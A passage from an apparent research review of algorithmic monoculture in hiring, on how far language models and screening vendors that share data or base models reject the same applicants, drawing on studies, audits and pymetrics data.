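CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, positive when they agree more and negative when they agree less. Suppose two models always give one definite answer, are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and give the same answer on 80% of them. They would agree on 65.3% by chance, so CAPA is 0.42. CAPA assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options. After correction for chance, however, it ranks pairs of models almost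 identically to the measure with a separate baseline for each question.

The people rejected by every decision-maker have to be counted directly, because their number cannbe worked out by comparing decision-makers in pairs. For example, if three employers each reject half of applicants, and any two of them both reject exactly a quarter, as independence predicts, the share rejected by all three can still be anywhere from zero to 25%.

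### What a baseline should explain

Tests of language models have the same problem, because questions differ in difficulty just as applicants differ. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) measured how much language models agree beyond what a statistical model from educational testing predicts. That model bases the chance of a correct answer on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Compared with baselines that used only accuracy, accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the apparent excess agreement, and some pairs of language models agreed slightly less than predicted.

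This might mean that the models are less alike than earlier work suggested, but Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if most of the models get it wrong in the same way. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the method classed the questions they all got wrong as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models became visible as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. Shared mistakes are therefore hardest to detect when nearly all the available models make them.

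Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. In hiring, a researcher could give each applicant a separate probability of rejection at each employer, set to 100% where the employer rejected them and 0% where it did not. The decisions would then be perfectly consistent with employers deciding independently, even if every employer had used the same model. Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to decide what the baseline may explain, testing several reasonable baselines, and including a diverse set of models. A baseline for systemic exclusion should arguably account for an applicant's lack of a required qualification, but not for a low score caused by shared training data.

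### Isolating the effect of sharing

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers need to know how many of the same people would be rejected by every employer if the employers used unshared systems with the same rejection rates. Suppose the three employers in the 80/20 example adopt systems with a common component, and the share of applicants rejected by all three rises from 26% to 35%. The new share is 2.8 times the 12.5% expected if the employers' decisions were independent, but only 1.35 times the share under their own unshared systems, because 13.5 of the 22.5 percentage points above the independent rate were present before the change.

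Experiments can make this comparison directly. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues trained one set of models on the same sample of data and another set on separate samples, then tested both sets on the same people. The two sets had nearly identical error rates, so a consistent difference in the ratio could be attributed to the shared sample.

This is much harder with deployed systems. For an example of hiring without a common vendor, the 2026 pymetrics study used data from an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Systemic rejections in that experiment were close to the independence baseline. But Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in their qualifications. Removing those differences would bring rejections closer to independence even if the companies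 judged applicants in similar ways. Comparing the experiment with pymetrics therefore does not separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of differences between applicants.

The alternative is to control for qualification by calculating the baseline separately for each group of similarly qualified people and then averaging. In the 80/20 example, this would give the correct figure of 26%. The measure of qualification must not come from the screening systems or share their biases, and a rough measure would control for only part of the difference between applicants. The pymetrics study had no independent measure of qualification. Job performance is an obvious choice, but employers observe it only for the people they hire.

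## Whether systems built on the same data or base model fail the same people

The component-sharing hypothesis predicts that models that share more components will fail more of the same people, even if they make no more mistakes in total. Bommasani and colleagues tested it in their 2022 paper, first on shared training data and then on shared foundation models.

### Models trained on the same records

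Bommasani and colleagues compared models trained on one shared sample with models trained on separate samples. They used German Credit, a standard research dataset of 1,000 bank customers marked as good or bad credit risks, and several tasks in which models predict facts about people from their answers to a US census survey.

Training models on the same sample generally raised the ratio of observed to expected systemic failures, but left accuracy about the same. The increase was larger for individuals than for racial groups, probably because separate samples from one population contain the same broad patterns and differ mainly in which unusual individuals they include. If lenders have historically treated one group worse, for example, models trained on different samples will all learn that pattern.

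These results support the hypothesis for shared data. But the experiments counted wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, so they do not show how many deserving people would lose access to credit.

### People missing from the shared sample

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of how a shared sample can produce such failures. If a group of qualified people makes up a small fraction *p* of the population, a random sample of *n* records contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. A sample without them contains no evidence that the group is qualified, so models trained on it may all reject the group's members while remaining highly accurate overall.

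Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the group, and ten employers train their models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group, which would leave all ten models without the evidence. If each employer has its own 1,000 records, the chance that all ten samples miss the group is about 1 in 22,000. The chance is the same if the employers pool those records into one shared sample of 10,000, so pooling protects against this problem as well as keeping the data separate.

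Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can make up for the missing records. An accurate model can accept only a few of the kinds of people it has never seen, since accepting many would cause too many mistakes, and nothing in the data distinguishes the qualified kind from the other unseen kinds. Even several models together will therefore accept only a small share of the unseen kinds, and at least half the time they will all reject the qualified one. Only more data helps in this case, and each tenfold cut in the risk that every model rejects the qualified kind requires about the same additional amount.

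Training can also involve randomness, such as random starting values for a model's weights. Cohen and colleagues therefore separate failures caused by the sample from failures caused by this internal randomness. A newly trained model might have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If the sample is entirely responsible, one sample in five leads to her rejection, and ten models trained on such a sample will all reject her. Her risk of ten rejections is still 20%. If internal randomness is entirely responsible, each model has an independent 20% chance of rejecting her, and her risk of ten rejections is about one in ten million. Two vendors that train the same type of model on the same data could thus make identical mistakes about one person and unrelated mistakes about another.

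### Adapting CLIP and RoBERTa

Vendors that build on one foundation model share a much larger component, trained on far more data than any of them could collect. Bommasani and colleagues tested this kind of sharing in the same paper and called the results mixed. For images, they adapted CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, to tasks such as spotting accessories in photographs of faces. For text, they used RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook.

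If the hypothesis is right, systems made by probing should be the most homogeneous, because the foundation model stays unchanged and they have nearly everything in common. Fine-tuned systems have less in common and should be less homogeneous. Systems trained from scratch should be the least homogeneous, because they share no foundation model.

On the face images, the systems trained from scratch had more homogeneous outcomes than those built on CLIP. On text, probing gave the most homogeneous outcomes, as the hypothesis suggests. But full fine-tuning and a lighter variant, which changes only a small part of the model, gave about equally homogeneous outcomes. If homogeneity depended only on how much of the model stays the same, the lighter variant should have been closer to probing.

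The image result may have arisen because the systems trained from scratch for different tasks still learned from the same collection of face photographs, and from nothing else. CLIP had already been trained on a much more varied set of images, which may have made the systems built on it less dependent on accidental patterns in the face photographs. If so, sharing a good foundation model reduced the harm from sharing a small dataset. Testing this would require varying the face data and the foundation model separately.

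Comparing ways of adapting RoBERTa also doesn't show whether two products built on RoBERTa fail more of the same people than two products built on different models, which is the question that matters most for vendors. The tasks were also unlike hiring. Detecting earrings and detecting necklaces are different problems, whereas employers that screen for similar jobs are solving nearly the same one.

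### Current models and different prompts

RoBERTa dates from 2019 and CLIP from 2021. Today a vendor can skip training and write instructions for a large language model, so vendors that use the same model share all of its weights. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) reports a large test of such models and compares two worries that seem to contradict each other. One is that every model will make the same decision about a person. The other is model multiplicity, in which many equally accurate models disagree about individuals, so a person's outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

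The study tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The models included leading commercial ones and open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one task, the model predicts a person's income from a census record written as text, with details such as age, schooling, occupation and weekly working hours. The code for the study, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, selects models whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best. This limits the comparison to models that a decision-maker might reasonably choose, and prevents weak models' random mistakes from inflating the disagreement.

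Gorecki and Hardt found that the models were similar, but that systematic exclusion, where no model decides in a person's favour, was "rare". Changing only the prompt made a single model's predictions vary somewhat, so employers that share a base model but word their prompts differently will not always reject the same people.

The finding about recourse is less reassuring than it sounds, because applicants do not get to try every model. Suppose 45 of 50 models would reject an applicant. She has recourse in principle, since the other five would accept her, but if she applies to three employers that each use a different one of the 50, picked at random, she has a 72% chance of being rejected by all three. Her position is worse if most employers in her field use a few popular models that would all reject her.

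The prompt variations were also modest. The code can present the record as a bulleted list, change the word that connects each feature to its value, alter how detailed the values are, and reorder the features, but the question stays the same. Real employers would give the model different job descriptions and priorities, which should produce more disagreement, although some of it would reflect differences between the jobs themselves.

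### Wording, order and layout

Studies of CV screening have found similar sensitivity, though they usually measure its effect on accuracy rather than on systemic rejection. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) had models choose between pairs of CVs for software engineering jobs, then repeated the test with reworded prompts. The score for choosing the better candidate fell by 0.06 on average when people reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, but barely changed when a language model reworded it. Even when the average score is stable, individual decisions can change, because two equally accurate prompts can reject different people.

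The order of the CVs matters too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models on picking the stronger of two CVs, and all four picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. An applicant's position and the people she is compared with will vary between employers, so this flaw makes her results vary somewhat even if every employer uses the same model and prompt.

How the employer asks for a judgement can also change the result. *Can AI Judge You?* had each model give a yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 to 100, then looked for the cut-off score that best matched that model's decisions. The best cut-offs ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that switched models but kept a cut-off of 60 could become much stricter or more lenient without meaning to.

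Instability in how models read a CV need not help applicants in the same way. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created candidate profiles at controlled levels of competence and turned each into several CVs that differed in wording, structure, polish and the quality of the text extracted from the document. They discarded any version that changed the evidence of competence. Six open models made unstable decisions about the same candidate, and the models that were better at identifying strong candidates were not reliably more stable. Several models were more accurate when used with the chat format they were trained on, but this did not remove the instability.

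Most people send much the same CV to every employer. If those employers share a model that gives the CV a low score because of its layout, the layout will count against the applicant each time. She could avoid this by changing the layout, but she would first have to suspect that it was the problem.

### Training runs and model versions

Fine-tuning a shared model adds another source of variation. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Model Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) studied language models fine-tuned on small amounts of tabular data, such as loan applications stored in rows and columns. Equally good models made conflicting predictions about the same record because of small differences in training, such as a few records added or removed, or a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training).

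This variation protects applicants only if employers use models from different training runs. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model once and sells it to 500 employers. If the random seed in that run leads the model to wrongly reject an applicant, it will repeat the error for every employer, even though a model from a second run might have accepted her.

Different versions of one company's models can also disagree. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3) judged the same CVs, and their final judgements were not unanimous on 39% of them. GPT-5.1 gave higher scores on average and the other two were more conservative, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in strictness. Such differences do little to protect an applicant from being rejected by every model. Suppose a lenient model accepts 70% of CVs and a strict one accepts 31%, all of which the lenient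 model also accepts. The two disagree on 39% of the CVs, but both reject everyone the lenient model rejects, so their rejections overlap as much as possible.

Employers using the same model and prompt could also get different results, because language models usually choose words partly at random. Evidence on how much variety this adds comes mostly from open-ended writing. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each further sample from a model adds less variety than the one before. Models asked for notable people in various professions named only 2% to 24% of those on a reference list, and never mentioned the film composers Hans Zimmer and John Williams. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that changing the prompt reliably made a model's answers more varied, but min-p sampling, a rule for choosing among likely next words, did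 not. These results suggest that resampling mostly produces outputs that were already likely, though they may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions, which are a much narrower kind of output.

### Identical CVs on a commercial platform

The clearest example from commercial products is the test in which identical CVs received different scores from the hiring platforms Talenteria and Manatal. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members used their real work histories to apply for jobs as a legal officer and a technologist. Each applied to ten identical listings, then submitted the same CV ten times to a single listing.

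Across the ten listings, Privacy International found that Talenteria's scores out of 10 ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist. Scores also varied when the same listing received repeated applications, so differences between the listings cannot fully explain these ranges. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving eight of the ten copies a 28% match, but it gave copies of a CV that ChatGPT had written for the same job scores as different as 55% and 78%.

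Talenteria also offered video interviews with an AI interviewer. The researchers gave scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the scores for the legal officer's answers ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

The effect of this variation depends on how close the applicant's score is to the cut-off. In the second phase of the test, the researchers told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the legal officer's applications scored below 6 and the rest did not. If each of her applications has a 20% chance of being rejected, and the scores vary independently, she has less than a 1% chance of being rejected by three employers in a row. The technologist's scores varied by more than a point but were all far below 6, so the technologist would be rejected everywhere.

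The filter was also inconsistent. It sent two of the technologist's applications, each scored 2.83, to the reject folder but did not reject others with the same score. It left the legal officer's two low-scoring applications unsorted. Privacy International suspected a technical fault, which would be a source of variation separate from the model's judgement.

The test covered only two people's CVs, on free trial accounts, so it shows that such variation occurs but not how common it is. Talenteria (2026) replied, accepting that scores may vary and adding that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. The tested model was from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, and Talenteria has since replaced it with GPT-5.

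### Fewer people rejected everywhere, and worse decisions

Random variation reduces systemic rejection because an applicant whom the model would normally reject is sometimes accepted, even if the variation is unrelated to ability. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and half of them are suitable. The employers share a fixed model that wrongly rejects 100 of the 500 suitable people and wrongly accepts 100 of the 500 unsuitable ones. Now suppose that a random fault reverses the model's verdict 10% of the time, independently at each employer. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the employers use separate models that are each as accurate as the fixed one and make independent mistakes.

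| | Correct decisions at each employer | Suitable people rejected by all three | Unsuitable people rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 800 | 100 | 400 |
| The same model with random reversals | 740 | 73 | 292 |
| Three separate models | 800 | 4 | 256 |

Each employer rejects 500 people in every case. The random fault reduces the number rejected by all three from 500 to 365, but each employer makes 60 more mistakes, and most of the people who escape systemic rejection are unsuitable. The separate models help suitable people far more without reducing accuracy, because each model, unlike the random fault, provides new evidence about the applicant.

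The third row is a best case, because in practice separate models also share some mistakes. The second row is closer to what happens when employers rerun one model. The scores vary around the model's usual score for the applicant, and if that usual score is wrong, the error affects every run. Privacy International found an apparent example in which both platforms consistently preferred CVs written by ChatGPT to those the applicants had written themselves, even though ChatGPT had left placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where the qualifications should have been. An applicant who wrote her own CV would face that preference at every employer on the platform, whatever the random part of her score.

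Making a shared model more consistent can therefore increase systemic rejection. Talenteria says it is trying to reduce the practical effect of variation through clearer scoring criteria, more structured extraction of evidence and review by recruiters. If better criteria and extraction removed the random part of the score, the legal officer would probably pass at every employer with a cut-off of 6, while someone whose scores now average 5.9 would be rejected by all of them unless a recruiter intervened.

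## Whether language models from different companies reject the same applicants

Several studies have found that models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and that more accurate models often share more of them. If one model underrates an applicant, another company's model may therefore underrate her too. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, she would get a second chance when the next employer used a different model, much as she would with a second recruiter.

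### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. They took the answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other leaderboard, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered open models, and they analysed 349 of these.

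When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so employers that chose these models for variety would have got very little. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

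A regression estimated how much each feature of a pair of models added to the rate at which they agreed on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer added 6.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, whereas two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.6 points more often than two average models.

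As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some of this agreement may arise because better models prefer wrong options that are nearly right.

### Sixty résumés and twenty firms

In a hiring test from the same study, 20 models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI scored 60 real résumés against 30 job advertisements from the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between each model's scores and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which was not a statistically significant difference. Errors in the human ratings can inflate these correlations, so 0.65 is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it appears.

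Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that all advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of their own ranking. If 20 firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used one of the 20 models, picked at random, about 20% got none. That is about the share that five or six firms with unrelated rankings would leave out, so by this measure applying to 20 firms gave an applicant between five and six separate chances.

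Exclusion was somewhat higher when every firm used a model from the same company, or when each used one of the companies' latest models. Both rates were much closer to the 20% for randomly chosen models than to the 75% for a single shared model. In this test, different models from one company provided nearly as much variety as models from several.

Some of the excluded 20% were rejected correctly. The résumés came in equal numbers from general IT, web development, and consulting and finance, and the models scored each one against advertisements from all three fields. Two thirds of the applicants for any job therefore had a background in another field, and competent models should agree about many of them. The 0.3% baseline assumes rankings that ignore the résumés, which no employer would want. The simulation does not show how many of the people without an interview were suitable.

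Gorecki and Hardt, by contrast, found that exclusion was rare, but they counted people as excluded only if none of 50 models favoured them. The simulation used at most 20 models, and every firm in it had to reject three quarters of its applicants.

Interviews are only part of hiring, so Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs. The results mostly agreed with Peng and Garg's theory. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms shared one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work when all firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

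In a smaller market, limited to applicants the researchers had rated, the highest-rated applicants did worst when all firms used the same model and best when firms used the companies' latest models, even though these were more alike than a random selection. Weaker models added variety, but their extra mistakes outweighed the benefit. The "latest" models included GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude Sonnet from October 2024, so the results do not describe the systems that vendors can buy today.

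### Before and after post-training

Companies that train their models separately may still use similar examples and ratings in post-training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines how post-training affects hiring decisions. The study tested ten open models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Nvidia, each before and after post-training.

Bone and colleagues created ten hiring decisions for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each decision had a job advertisement and two candidates, with details sampled from large datasets of real vacancies and online career profiles. A candidate's profile listed a name, job title, degree, college, graduation year and five skills, and the model had to choose one candidate to interview. The researchers then made eight versions of one candidate by changing the name to signal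 race and sex, and the graduation year to signal an age under 35 or over 45. Each model judged every version 20 times, with that candidate listed first in half of the trials.

A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share would be about 1% if each model independently had an even chance of preferring either candidate, and 50% if all ten always agreed.

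Much of the rise could have occurred because some models were poor at the task before post-training. At that stage, candidates' qualifications, demographics and occupation together explained only 3% of the variation in the choices of one model, Moonlight, and 6% in those of another, Granite 4. After post-training, they explained 12% and 29%. If a few of the ten models choose almost at random, nine of them will rarely agree. Suppose five models always reject the same half of candidates, and the other five each have a 50% chance of rejecting any candidate. About 9% of candidates would count as excluded. If the second five made the same choices as the first, the share would rise to 50%. No employer would want to screen applicants with models that choose at random, so the lower figure would not be a realistic alternative.

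In this test, every model also compares a candidate with the same single rival. Losing all ten comparisons does not mean that ten employers would reject her, because she would face different competitors at each. In a second test, the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10. Exclusion ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across demographic groups before post-training, and from 47% to 55% after it. These levels are not comparable with those in the main test, where one of the two candidates always wins, but exclusion rose after post-training in both.

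### Agreement on qualifications and agreement on bias

Models can agree because they favour the same qualifications or because they are biased against the same groups. To separate the two, Bone and colleagues first averaged each model's choices over the eight versions of a candidate, which removes the effect of race, sex and age. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' averaged choices by 0.38. The researchers then measured how each model's choices changed when the name or graduation year no longer indicated a young white man. Post-training raised the correlation between models in these changes by only 0.09.

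Most of the additional agreement was therefore unrelated to demographic bias, and Bone and colleagues attribute it mainly to better selection on qualifications. They measured how closely the wording of a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the advertisement. These measures explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Race, sex and age explained about 1.5% in both cases.

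The evidence for better selection is limited, because similar wording is only a rough guide to who would do a job well and most of the variation was unexplained. Averaging over the eight versions also does not remove the effect of the rest of the profile, including the college. If all ten models marked down applicants from Williams College, as in Creel and Hellman's example, their agreement would be counted as unrelated to bias.

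The clearest shared bias was against older candidates. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates in the over-40 group and 14.5% of those in the under-40 group. Bone and colleagues used these labels for candidates whose graduation dates implied they were over 45 or under 35. Post-training increased the age penalty by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and increased it in eight of the ten models. Changes in the treatment of race and sex were smaller and came largely from a few models. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after it. The gap between the most and least excluded groups therefore grew in percentage points, but the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from nearly three to less than two.

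Older and younger candidates had the same job titles, so a model might have taken an early graduation date as a sign of slow career progress. Employers that used such models would shut out older people more often, whatever the reason for the penalty.

AllenAI has published versions of its model Olmo from successive stages of post-training. The age penalty doubled from about 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It hardly changed in the two later stages, which train the model on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the weight that Olmo gave to matching skills. It is unknown whether developers could keep that improvement without the age penalty, and since Olmo is only one model, others may not follow the same pattern.

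The models were much smaller than leading commercial systems, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and they read short profiles instead of full résumés.

### Leading commercial models

The closest evidence on shared mistakes among recent commercial models comes from tasks other than hiring. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two AI-written answers and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. With that correlation, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

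Buying models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Across six commercial models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a commercial model and a small open one was only 0.07. Differences in accuracy limit that correlation to about 0.5, but 0.07 is far below the limit, so the small models did make different mistakes, as well as many more of them.

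*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines how models grade work against written criteria, a task closer to candidate assessment. The study tested lower-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek alongside Jev, a specialised classifier. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the four systems agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, agreement was 0.38 among the systems and 0.18 between the systems and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A human rater's agreement with the other raters was 0.50.

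On six of the seven sets, all four systems also gave lower marks on average than people did. If employers set a pass mark based on human grading, models from several companies might therefore reject many of the same borderline candidates. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, in which case the systems applied a different standard but did not necessarily misjudge the work. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated Jev's errors.

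The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably overstates how alike the models' judgements are, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, and the human figures came from different questions.

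Recent evidence from hiring covers only the average treatment of groups. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models from eight providers whether to advance candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates came in pairs that were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. *Can AI Judge You?* found little or no name bias in the four models it tested, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

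Small average gaps can hide larger effects on individuals. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, changing the name reversed the decision of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 15% of pairs. Most of these reversals offset each other, so the average gap was 3 points. The audit measured each model's gap separately, so it does not show whether other companies' models would reject applicants with the same names.

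### Training data, post-training or better judgement

The critics' case against monoculture is stronger if this agreement comes from a shared quirk than if it comes from better judgement of who can do the job. Shared training data is a plausible cause because developers draw on many of the same public sources, such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Before post-training, the models Bone and colleagues tested already agreed more than chance would predict. But shared web text cannot easily explain why Hossain and colleagues found so little overlap between the errors of commercial models and small open ones, since both are trained on it.

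Post-training could make models more alike if developers train them on similar examples. The shared age penalty fits this explanation. So does the change in racial bias after 2023, which Gao and colleagues think post-training may have caused. Hossain and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by training three small models on preferences, but the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They used about 200 examples and 100 training steps, so the result shows only that this brief training did not create the strong correlation seen in commercial models.

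Some of the agreement between models must come from better judgement. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified of two candidates in 96% of pairs, and that larger, newer models generally did better than small ones. Two models that are each right 96% of the time will agree on at least 92% of such pairs, even if different companies built them.

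As with the human ratings of résumés, models can appear to share an error when they are right and the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 4% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, and several models each make independent mistakes on 4% of cases. Each model would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the reference answers barely changed the correlation among small open models. But those models made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong reference answers could have little effect. The effect could be larger for the commercial models, which are more accurate.

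However, better judgement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* examined 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a measure of how similarly models produce their text. Models that were more alike on this measure were more likely to fail together, even after the analysis accounted for their ability and for similarities in meaning. Groups of models selected to differ on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups.

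Pairs of equally qualified candidates would provide a clearer test, because neither candidate is the correct choice. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that models often picked one even when they could declare a tie. If models from different companies consistently picked the same person, better judgement could not explain their agreement. That agreement would have the same effect as the shared model that always rejects Juan in favour of an equally qualified Alice.

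### What a second supplier changes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how much difference a second model can make. Applied to hiring, it gives the chance that two models both wrongly reject a suitable applicant:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model wrongly rejects suitable people, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the overlap added by their correlation.

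Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements. They read each model's judgement with a small classifier trained on its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 if the models came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families.

Suppose these correlations held for hiring and each model wrongly rejected 10% of suitable applicants. Two employers using the same fixed model would reject the same 10%. If they used different models from one family, the share rejected by both would fall to 4.2%, and with models from different families it would be 3.3%. Most of the benefit would come from using a second model, and little from buying it from another company. If the other company's model wrongly rejected 15% of suitable applicants, the share rejected by both would be 4.3%,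 and the advantage of the lower correlation would disappear.

Two models were about as likely to accept the same false statement whether they came from one family or from different families. With the same type of classifier, the rates were 9.8% for one family and 8.9% for different families. With another type, they were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairing different families gave no benefit. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. An employer looking for a model that would give applicants a real second chance would therefore have to test particular pairs on the same people, because it could learn little from the suppliers' names.

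## What deployed systems show

Tests on stored CVs show whether models agree, but not how often those models screen real applicants or what happens to those applicants. The largest dataset on real applicants comes from the hiring vendor pymetrics, which supplied it to Bommasani and colleagues for their 2026 study. Under their agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not veto the findings. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

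### How pymetrics scored applicants

An employer that used pymetrics sent its applicants to a website to play 12 or 16 short games. The games measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and altruism. To turn the results into a recommendation, pymetrics trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, for each client:

1. The employer chose at least 50 of its current employees in the role, whose game results served as examples of a good fit.
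2. Pymetrics took the results of random people in its database as examples of the opposite.
3. The trained classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1.
4. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and a score below it meant "do not recommend".

The classifier therefore learned what distinguished the chosen employees from other players, which may differ from what makes someone good at the job. The employer influenced the result mainly by choosing those employees.

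These were small models that one vendor trained for particular roles, not foundation models. They still had a lot in common, because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. But some employers saw the scores as three colours or five tiers, and the study has no record of how they used them.

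### Failing at every position

Most people (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position, so systemic rejection could be studied only among the other 534,000. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The observed rate also exceeded the study's own, more exact baseline for every number of applications.

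Some employers shared a model as well as a vendor. The 42 models that served more than one company linked 142 pairs of employers. However, few people were assessed by the same model at two employers, so most of the excess must come from different models that evaluated the same game results in similar ways.

The 4% figure is based on positions rather than employers. The average employer had 11 positions, and 555 models covered all 1,746 positions, so someone's ten applications may have included several to one employer or several scored by the same model. The group who made ten applications probably also included a larger share of people whom employers had already turned down, because those who find a job usually stop applying.

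Differences between applicants could explain the excess even if the employers had shared nothing. Suppose that 15% of applicants have an 87.5% chance of rejection at any position, everyone else has a 34% chance, and each decision is independent. The average rejection rate is then 42%, about 10% of people who apply to four positions are rejected from all four, and about 4% of people who apply to ten are rejected from all ten. These rates almost exactly match the pymetrics data.

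In the pymetrics data, the vendor probably caused some of these lasting differences, since it kept each person's results unchanged for most of a year. But if the games measured something that matters for the work, employers using unrelated tests would have rejected many of the same people. Without an independent measure of ability, there is no way to tell the two explanations apart in this study.

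### Applying more widely

People might have failed everywhere because they applied to jobs that did not suit them. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score applicants for positions they had never applied to. This was possible because the models always give the same score to the same game results. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models.

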